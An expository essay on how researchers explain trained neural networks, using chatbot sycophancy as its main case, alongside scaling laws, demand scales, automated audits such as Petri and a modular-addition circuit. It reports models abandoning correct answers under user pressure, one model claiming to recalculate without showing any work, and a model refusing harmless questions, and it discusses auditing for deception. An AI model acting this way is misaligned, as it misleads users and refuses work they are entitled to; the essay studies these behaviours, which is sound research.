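# Explaining trained neural networks by behaviour, by mechanism and by collective concepts

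## What there is to explain in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Such networks translate, write software and hold conversations. Researchers explain their outputs in three main ways. Behavioural explanations use only inputs, outputs and the patterns among them. Mechanistic explanations break the internal computation into parts and specify what each part does. Other explanations use collective concepts, which apply to many parts together but not to any single part, as temperature applies to a gas but not to a molecule.

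### Weights, activations and tokens

The smallest working unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. With two inputs, the activation is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where b is the constant. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the constant is zero, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −1, which the function turns into 0. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next.

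A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through its layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Besides neurons, the layers contain attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. Without attention heads, the position where the answer begins would hold no information about the question. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes.

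Training starts from random weights. The program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that follows in some text, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, developers train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, but they never write a rule for, say, dealing with an annoyed user.

The makers therefore know every weight and can recompute every activation. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, observes that networks are in this sense completely transparent, and that the feeling of still not knowing something points to a further goal. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue more harshly that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant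 function, would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Right and wrong answers come from the same kinds of multiplication and addition, and a list of several billion such operations does not show which ones made the answer right or wrong.

As Thompson stresses, an explanation answers a question about why some phenomenon occurs, so "explaining the network" can only be shorthand for explaining something it does.

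### One question and three kinds of answer

One such phenomenon to explain is a chatbot dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers treat this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user rather than give an accurate answer.

Only some changes of answer need explaining here. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that abandons a correct answer when the user has offered no new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence. The difference is clear in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, for which Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback from the user. On arithmetic problems, most kinds of civil pushback made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo the calculation, and it abandoned its wrong answers far more often than its right ones. Claude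 Haiku 4.5 showed the kind of change that needs explaining. When told that the user was fairly confident of the opposite, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one transcript it said it was recalculating carefully, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong number. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information make models abandon correct answers but do not lead them to correct wrong ones, a pattern that clearly does not hold for Sonnet 4.6.

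A behavioural answer gives the conditions under which models adopt a user's false answer, and how often. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 models on two-option questions for which each model preferred the true answer. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured the false one. Models switched in 17% of cases when the user was "very unsure", and in 24%, 34% and 47% as the stated certainty rose to "very sure". When the prompt only identified the user, for example as a professor, without endorsing an answer, models switched less than 1% of the time.

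De Marez and colleagues go beyond the table of rates by defining a margin, S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer). They note that a switch happens only when the user's sentence lowers S by more than its starting value. Two models can therefore have the same switching rate even though one may start with a small margin and the other with a large margin that falls more under pressure. They call the size of this drop "mechanistic" sensitivity, which slightly overstates what they measure, since they calculate it entirely from output probabilities.

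Only some models, in some set-ups, yield more to a more confident user. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found a similar rise with confidence in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though on debatable topics with no right answer. The user in that experiment, as in the previous one, did not object to anything the model had already said. Huang and Zhang had models commit to an answer first, on moral questions, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Only one of ten models, Claude Sonnet 5, gave way clearly more at each step of the user's confidence. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. A hesitant user raised its rate of changed verdicts by 36 percentage points over the matched replay, while a certain user raised it by 11.

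A mechanistic answer identifies the parts of the network through which the user's opinion affects the reply. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied three open models with seven to nine billion weights. They kept only science questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but incorrectly when the user had named a wrong option. Their main method was a form of intervention, which means changing an internal part to see how the output changes. They ran the plain question, saved the activations at the last token, and pasted them, one layer at a time, into the run that contained the user's opinion. If this restored the correct answer, the activations they had replaced must have been transmitting the opinion's effect.

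In Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, pasting began to restore the correct answer from about layer 12. For comparison, Chen and colleagues took prompts with no opinion in them and swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter. Pasting into that run did almost nothing before layer 17. So the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it biases the retrieval. A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion, and deleting them removed most of the yielding with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal runs through more heads.

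These heads also responded to opinions in other forms, including descriptions that shared no words with the answer they favoured. When the challenge was just "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential heads were the same, and several of the new ones encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This fits a behavioural finding by Huang and Zhang that models' rankings under a stated opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings under a bare challenge. The match is only suggestive because the two studies used different models, but "the user objects" seems to cover at least two phenomena.

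A collective answer is that the model yields because of a trait, sycophancy, that it represents across many parts at once. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, averaged the difference between a model's activations on agreeing and on honest answers. They then subtracted the resulting pattern at one middle layer while the model answered opinion questions. This intervention, called steering, lowered agreement with the user in both models they tried, though in one of them random patterns of the same size also lowered it somewhat. Sycophancy may not be a single trait. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found three internally distinct modes of it that share one direction.

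### What philosophers require of an explanation

Whether all three answers explain anything depends on what an explanation has to do, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) sets out the main positions and applies them to networks.

Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from a law together with the particular circumstances. For example, a steel bearing rolls across a table because magnets attract metals that contain iron and somebody has brought a magnet near. He added a statistical version for cases where the law only makes the event more probable, such as breast cancer in someone with a BRCA1 mutation. The behavioural answer follows the same pattern, since it says that this model gave way because the user was very sure and models often give way to very sure users. The law is the weak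 point, because a generalisation that holds for the 56 models in one experiment but fails for most of the ten in another is a poor premise for a derivation.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity cannot make a phenomenon less explainable. If one law is replaced with a hundred that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows and is only harder to understand. By that reasoning, a derivation with billions of steps would still explain its conclusion, whereas Millière and Buckner would call it a re-description. Erasmus and colleagues' logic seems sound, but it shifts the difficulty from explaining to understanding, because a person who asks why the chatbot gave in wants an answer short enough to use.

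Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver replace laws with mechanisms. On their account, an explanation identifies the entities involved, their activities, and the organisation through which they bring about the phenomenon, from a starting condition to an end, without gaps. For example, in the textbook account of how a cell builds a protein, messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, the ribosome moves along it, and the finished protein comes off. The work on attention heads identifies entities, a rough activity for each group and an order of events. To close the gaps, one would also need to know how an early head detects that something is an opinion, and the operation by which its output redirects the later heads.

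In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies of networks find a part that causally affects the output but don't specify how it works. They point to work on factual recall, in which researchers located the layers that carry a fact and then found that the location was a poor guide to where to edit the fact.

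James Woodward's account is the most permissive of the three. He holds that an explanation shows what a phenomenon depends on, and so answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On his account, one thing causes another if some possible change to the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Changing only the user's stated certainty changes the switching rate, deleting the early heads removes most of the yielding, and subtracting the sycophancy pattern reduces agreement. All three answers qualify as explanations, including the first, which does not involve examining the network's internals. However, they answer different what-if questions. A table of results for different wordings does not show what happens when a head is missing, and studying the heads of an eight-billion-weight model does not show how often a much larger one yields.

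### Levels of description, functions and collective concepts

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed another scheme. He distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware runs the procedure. For the chatbot, the top level might be "give the best answer to the question, in light of what the user has written". The procedure would be to detect the user's opinion and then retrieve an answer influenced by it. In research on networks, the hardware usually means the particular heads, neurons and weights, not the chip they run on.

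Vilas and colleagues recommend working on all three levels together, since researchers can use findings at one level to decide what to look for at another. In their example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but understood what each structure contributed only after someone proposed the computational steps.

Collective concepts differ from descriptions at Marr's top level, although both leave out the details. A statement of function specifies what a system does or is for, and it can be true of systems that have nothing in common inside. "It predicts the next token" is true of every language model, so it cannot explain why some models give in to a user who disagrees and others do not. A collective concept describes the joint state of a system's parts, and a researcher needs a rule for computing it from those parts. For sycophancy, the rule computes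 how far the activations at some layer extend along the measured pattern. That number can be high or low before the reply begins, and it can turn out to be unrelated to the reply.

The word "sycophancy" can refer to a behaviour or to a pattern of activations, which invites confusion. De Marez and colleagues use it for the behaviour, while the steering experiments use it for both. The claim that the pattern produces the behaviour is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Jain and colleagues could induce most of the behaviour of two of their modes by adding a few directions to the activations, but removing the same directions from a model that was already behaving sycophantically changed very little.

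### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Success at prediction or control is often mistaken for explanation. Statisticians speak of "explained variance" when one quantity predicts another, and Thompson warns that this use of the word has little to do with scientific explanation. A model that forecasts brain activity accurately may not explain why the activity occurs. Similarly, a company could record how often its chatbot yields to each of a thousand objections and forecast next month's rate to within a percentage point without knowing why the chatbot yields.

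People can also control a network's behaviour without explaining it. Dubois and colleagues reduced sycophancy by having the model rewrite the user's assertion as a question before answering it. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it didn't require looking inside the network. Kelkar and colleagues got much of the effect of their sycophancy pattern from patterns extracted for general roles such as "skeptic" and "judge", even though these lie at nearly right angles to it. Adding the patterns for two other roles, "scientist" and "contrarian", reduced sycophancy in one model, while subtracting them reduced it in the other. Someone with a test set can find out by trial whether to add or subtract a pattern, and so reduce sycophancy with very little idea of what the pattern acts on.

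Millière and Buckner hold that knowing a network's mechanisms allows kinds of control that descriptions and laws do not. Deleting the opinion-carrying heads supports this view, since no change of wording would have singled out those heads. But the rewriting trick came from a behavioural regularity alone, and it worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

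## The case for explaining networks by their behaviour

Dubois and colleagues found their rewriting trick by varying the wording of prompts and recording the replies, much as a biologist varies an animal's surroundings and records its behaviour. Supporters of the behavioural view hold that such work can produce general laws, and that these laws count as explanations.

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Behaviour*, proposed a scientific field devoted to the behaviour of AI systems. They argued that people have to understand how these systems behave to control them, benefit from them and limit the harm they do. They took four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. Only one concerns the mechanism that produces a behaviour. The others are how the behaviour develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved.

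Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, proposed running language models through the kinds of experiments psychologists use on people. These experiments compare conditions that differ in one respect, whereas a benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test questions. De Marez and colleagues, for example, changed only how sure the user claimed to be. However, tests made for people can mislead when the subject is a machine. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of their own traits don't match their behaviour, and recommends combining behavioural experiments with study of the models' internals.

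### Why start with behaviour

The simplest argument is that networks affect people through their behaviour. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the recommendation harms the patient whatever activations led to it, and a regulator who wants to reduce such advice has to measure how often models give it. But past observations cover only the situations that somebody has tried, and the regulator also cares about future questions. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well researchers can extend the regularities they find to new cases.

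Behavioural findings can also hold across models with different internal mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. A law about yielding to a stated opinion could cover all three models whose internals Chen and colleagues studied, while a diagram of Llama's attention heads covers only Llama. Researchers still have to check how widely each regularity holds, as the mixed results on user confidence show.

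A further argument comes from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues criticised their field's reliance on switching groups of neurons on or off to test whether they are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. They argued that analysing the behaviour itself, through theory and experiment, is as important for understanding and should usually come first. Someone who doesn't know what a system is doing can't tell which of its parts matter for doing it.

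He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to AI in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. They point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to show how its nervous system produces its behaviour. They also repeat Marr's advice to start the study of bird flight with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers. Using deception as their main example, they argue that researchers should settle what counts as lying for a language model, and which features of the input determine whether it lies, before looking for a deception circuit. They judged that most research had started with the circuits.

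This seems right as advice about where to begin, but it is too strong as a rule that the behaviour must be fully described before any search for mechanisms. Chen and colleagues sorted their questions by the model's answers before they looked for heads, which supports Krakauer's order. But their later finding about "Are you sure?" is a reason to go back and divide the behaviour more finely.

### A law for prediction error

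A list of test results would be a poor rival to a mechanism. The best-known attempt at a law concerns a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability P to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln P, and researchers average this over many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

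L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

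In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted it badly. Their estimates were E = 1.817, A = 482.0, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.4 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 10 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, these give a loss of 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.197, or 2.17. Ten times as many weights would lower the loss to 2.09, while ten times as much text instead would lower it to 2.06. The extra text raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token from about 11% to 13%. By the same formula, this probability could not rise above about 16%, however large the model or its training text.

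The formula goes a little beyond a strictly behavioural description, since it includes the model's size and training. But it does not refer to what any weight does, and developers who can afford more computation can use it to decide how to divide that computation between a larger model and more text.

Its predictions depend on the constants, however. The 2022 constants, as printed, give the same model a loss of 2.19, very close to the newer estimate. But they give a gain of 0.16 from ten times as much text, compared with 0.11 using the newer constants. Two curves can therefore fit existing models about equally well but give different predictions for the effect of changing them. The constants also apply to only one type of network and one body of text, so a developer who changes either has to fit them again.

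### Predicting success from what a question demands

A low loss doesn't show which questions a model will answer correctly, and an average benchmark score shows little more. A model that scores 80% on a mathematics test presumably fails hard items more often than easy ones, but the score doesn't show which items are hard.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to close this gap by measuring questions and models on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or modelling other people's minds. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for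 reasoning about quantities. The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions that made no higher demand on any other scale, plotted the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. The ability is meant to be a property of the model that doesn't depend on the choice of questions. If somebody padded the test with hundreds of copies of its level-5 questions, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

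To predict which questions each language model would get right, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on only the questions' 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard each answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. The figures below, averaged over the 15 language models, give the chance that a predictor rates a question the language model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5.

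| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama model trained on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word statistics of the question text | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predict performance no better than a language model trained for the purpose, but they do better on benchmarks that the predictor wasn't trained on, where word statistics no longer help. This is good evidence that the scales measure something general about difficulty. The forecasts lost most accuracy on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Since o1 was the strongest model in the study and later models are stronger, the scales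 need harder questions before anyone can rely on them for current systems. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had few good questions at level 5 or above.

The scales can also distinguish between failures that produce similar scores. In the version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on an olympiad mathematics test and 59.1% on GPQA, a science test. GPQA demands less reasoning but more knowledge of natural and applied science, so raising the two scores would require different improvements.

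### One correct answer and sixteen

Demand scales predict how often a model will succeed on questions of a certain kind, but not whether it will succeed again on the same question or on one that differs only in detail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, whose members require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

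The strictest score is the estimated chance of getting sixteen answers right, four on each question in a family. Suppose that a model answers each of the four questions six times and makes one mistake. It has then answered 23 of 24 attempts correctly, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question it missed exclude the wrong answer, so its score for the family is one third.

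The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which counts a question only if all sixteen attempts are right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra went from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. If Astra's errors had been spread randomly across all attempts, it would have got all sixteen right on only about 70% of questions. Its actual score is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

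Models from different companies often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three versions combined. This behavioural regularity holds across models with different designs and training, but it does not match what people find difficult. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had the most trouble with tasks such as counting objects, which people find easy.

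Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused an error in at least one of several earlier models, so their figures overstate how often everyday requests go wrong. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable. People working with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right on a single attempt, which is below the best models' scores, and nobody tested whether the same people would be right four times in a row.

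### Audits by other models

Exam questions suit behaviour that fits into one reply, but a multiple-choice test will not detect that a model deceives its user halfway through a long task. Anthropic also argues that possible behaviours are far too numerous and complex for people to test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, a program that uses other models to do the testing. An auditor model receives a short instruction about what to look for, plays the user and invents the setting, including any files or tools. The target model responds over many turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy.

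Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, generates tests to measure a single trait that the researcher specifies. Petri is more useful for finding unexpected behaviour, and Bloom for measuring how strong a known behaviour is.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows how Petri can compare the effects of different training data. GPT-5.5 served as both auditor and judge, and the targets were versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on different selections from a set of conversations. Each version went through 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns, with 100 starting instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more worrying, the original model averaged 2.82. Training on all the conversations gave 2.95, training on half of them gave 3.04, and training on a selection that left out examples forecast to have bad effects gave 2.91. These differences are small,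 and scores for the same kind of failure tend to move together, so 1,500 audits carry much less information than 1,500 independent measurements. The paper claims only that careful selection did better than keeping half the data, not that it did better than using all of it.

The quality of such results depends on the situations that the auditor invents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that an auditor working from nothing can produce contrived or inconsistent scenes, with clues that they are tests. It proposes starting from a transcript of real work, which the auditor then continues for several turns. A developer also has an obvious conflict of interest when its own tool audits its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic passed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian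 Labs*).

### Which what-if questions the laws answer

Much of this work meets Woodward's standard for an explanation, because researchers changed the conditions themselves. Kelly and colleagues, for example, varied how much a model could reason before answering. When they cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on visual tasks it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. So the length of the model's reasoning strongly affects its errors on the first group of tasks but hardly affects its errors on visual ones. This explains some of the model's behaviour without examining the network's internals, and it also suggests where to look inside, since the visual errors probably arise before the written reasoning begins.

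Explanations by ability are harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues estimate the DeepSeek model's ability in quantitative reasoning at 4.5. They argue that the model would do only slightly worse on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, if its ability were 3, and much worse if it were 1. But nobody can lower this ability directly to test the claim. The ability is a summary of successes and failures, so "it failed because its ability was too low" comes close to explaining one failure by pointing to others. The reply is that the summary comes from one set of questions and predicts results on another, which an empty restatement could not do. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's size largely determines its knowledge abilities, while models that reason in writing are stronger at logic and mathematics. These findings give developers some idea of how to raise an ability, but don't show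 what in the network has to change.

The demand scales are least useful for the question that most of the 18 models failed. The three related questions require the same skill at about the same difficulty, so a rubric would presumably rate all four alike and predict the same success rate for each. Behavioural researchers could keep changing the failed question one detail at a time until the models got it right, but this would only show which detail matters, not how the models process it.

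## The case for explaining networks by their mechanisms

A researcher has to study a model's parts to learn how it processes a question. Mechanists expect an explanation of a behaviour to identify the parts of the network that produce it, specify what each part does, and correctly predict how the behaviour changes when someone alters a part.

### Variables that correspond to parts

Carl Craver, one of the philosophers who replaced laws with mechanisms in accounts of explanation, applied this standard to mathematical models in neuroscience in a 2011 paper with David Kaplan. They argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism behind it, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

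One of Kaplan and Craver's examples concerns people who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, they switch abruptly to mirror-image movements. A well-known equation predicts the switch using the timing difference between the fingers. Kaplan and Craver held that the equation describes the switch without explaining it, because nothing in it stands for a nerve, a muscle or a region of the brain.

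Most behavioural laws about networks fail this test. In the formula for a language model's loss, N and D count weights and tokens, but the exponents α and β don't correspond to anything inside the network. An ability score of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning doesn't correspond to a component either. Both can still be explanatory on Woodward's more permissive account, but neither can predict what happens when someone damages or replaces a part of the network.

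Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four criteria for mechanistic explanations of AI:

- The explanation is model-level: it concerns the network that turns text into probabilities, not the surrounding program that picks tokens or calls other software.
- It is ontic, meaning that the things it refers to exist in the network and aren't convenient fictions.
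- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable: some possible result would count against it.

"The chatbot gave in because models often give in to very confident users" fails the third criterion because it relies on a general law. "It gave in because its purpose is to please users" also fails because a purpose is not a step in a process.

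Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways for an explanation to be faithful to a model. A behaviourally faithful explanation yields the same outputs as the model. An explanatorily faithful one also matches the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Suppose two children are asked for seven times eight, and one recalls 56 from the times tables while the other adds seven eights. Explaining the second child's answer as recall would correctly predict 56 but be wrong about how the child got it.

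The first criterion has a drawback. A chatbot that works on a task for an hour makes very many passes through its network, and often uses other programs in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network alone may not explain such a system. They also accept that the whole approach depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new inputs, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If the conjecture is false, even a perfectly faithful explanation might be of no use to anyone.

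### Practical reasons to look for mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires mechanistic explanations because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. A common kind of explanation tool highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Here it would highlight the label, showing that it mattered but not why. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

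Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed the weakness. But such testing could have revealed it, since anyone who thought of labelling an apple would have found the mistake without examining any neurons. The stronger argument for examining the neurons is that they give us reason to expect the same mistake with other objects and words.

They recommend three activities from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from the resulting account. Chris Olah and colleagues did all three for curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the curve-detecting neurons back through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and found that early neurons detect short edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves.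 One of the researchers then followed this account to write a new set of weights by hand, without training. The hand-made detector responded to images much as the trained one did. A badly wrong account would have been very unlikely to produce this result.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more pressing case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that a character in a video game speaks a line because somebody programmed it, but nobody can say precisely why a language model chose one word over another. Tests of behaviour are weakest at detecting deception. He compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is clearly unreliable. He also notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they can't use opaque models to make them. He wants something like a medical scan that would reveal most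 of a model's faults, and in 2025 he expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Whether such a scan is possible depends on how well researchers can establish what a part of a network does.

### Deleting and replacing parts

A part of a network can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. Researchers therefore test whether a part contributes by intervening on it, mainly in two ways.

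The first is deletion, or ablation. The researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and records the outputs, then sets the activation of one part, such as an attention head, to zero or to its average over many inputs. The later layers compute as usual from the altered activations, and the researcher compares the new outputs with the old ones. If the behaviour disappears while unrelated abilities survive, the network needed that part for that behaviour. The average is usually a safer replacement than zero, because later layers may never normally receive a zero, and the resulting damage would then reveal little about what the part does. A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, since another part may do the same work.

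Patching, which Chen and colleagues used to trace the effect of the user's opinion, replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. Suppose a model's margin in favour of the true answer is 2 on the plain question and −1 when the user favours the false one. If pasting in one head's activation from the plain question raises the margin from −1 to 1.4, the patch restores 2.4 of the 3 lost points, a score of 80%. Deletion shows that a network depends on a part, while patching can also show what information the part carries, because the two inputs differ in only one respect.

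Ayonrinde and Jaburi build both methods into a definition of representation, which they adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions. First, the pattern must correlate with the property. Second, removing the information must make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, pasting the pattern into a run on another input must make the model treat that input as if it had the property. The third condition requires that the model can be wrong, which correlation alone does not.

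### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known complete example is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Its answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer network, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

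Addition of this kind works like a clock, where five hours after nine is two. A clock turns each number into an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. The network can't store an angle directly, but it can store the angle's sine and cosine. Let w be the angle for one step around the circle. The network first looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

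cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last step is a weighted sum, which a layer of weights can compute.

This is easy to check by adding 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, where each step is 30°. The 9 becomes 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and the 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. The candidate 2, at 60°, scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The candidate 3 scores 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, scores −1.

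The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when w(a+b−c) is a whole number of turns. In the network, w is k/113 of a turn for some whole number k, so k(a+b−c) must be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a+b−c itself must be a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

The network uses five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which researchers call frequencies. One frequency alone would separate the candidates poorly. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost exactly one full turn. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores only 1.40. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 23 and 104, each score 2.59. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the principle is the same.

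Nanda and colleagues found this pattern in the weights and activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores use almost only ten patterns across the neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The researchers then used interventions to test whether the network's answers depended on these patterns.

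| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Deleting everything except the patterns improves the network's performance, which suggests that the parts the explanation leaves out contribute mostly noise. Few explanations of complex systems in any science pass a test this strict.

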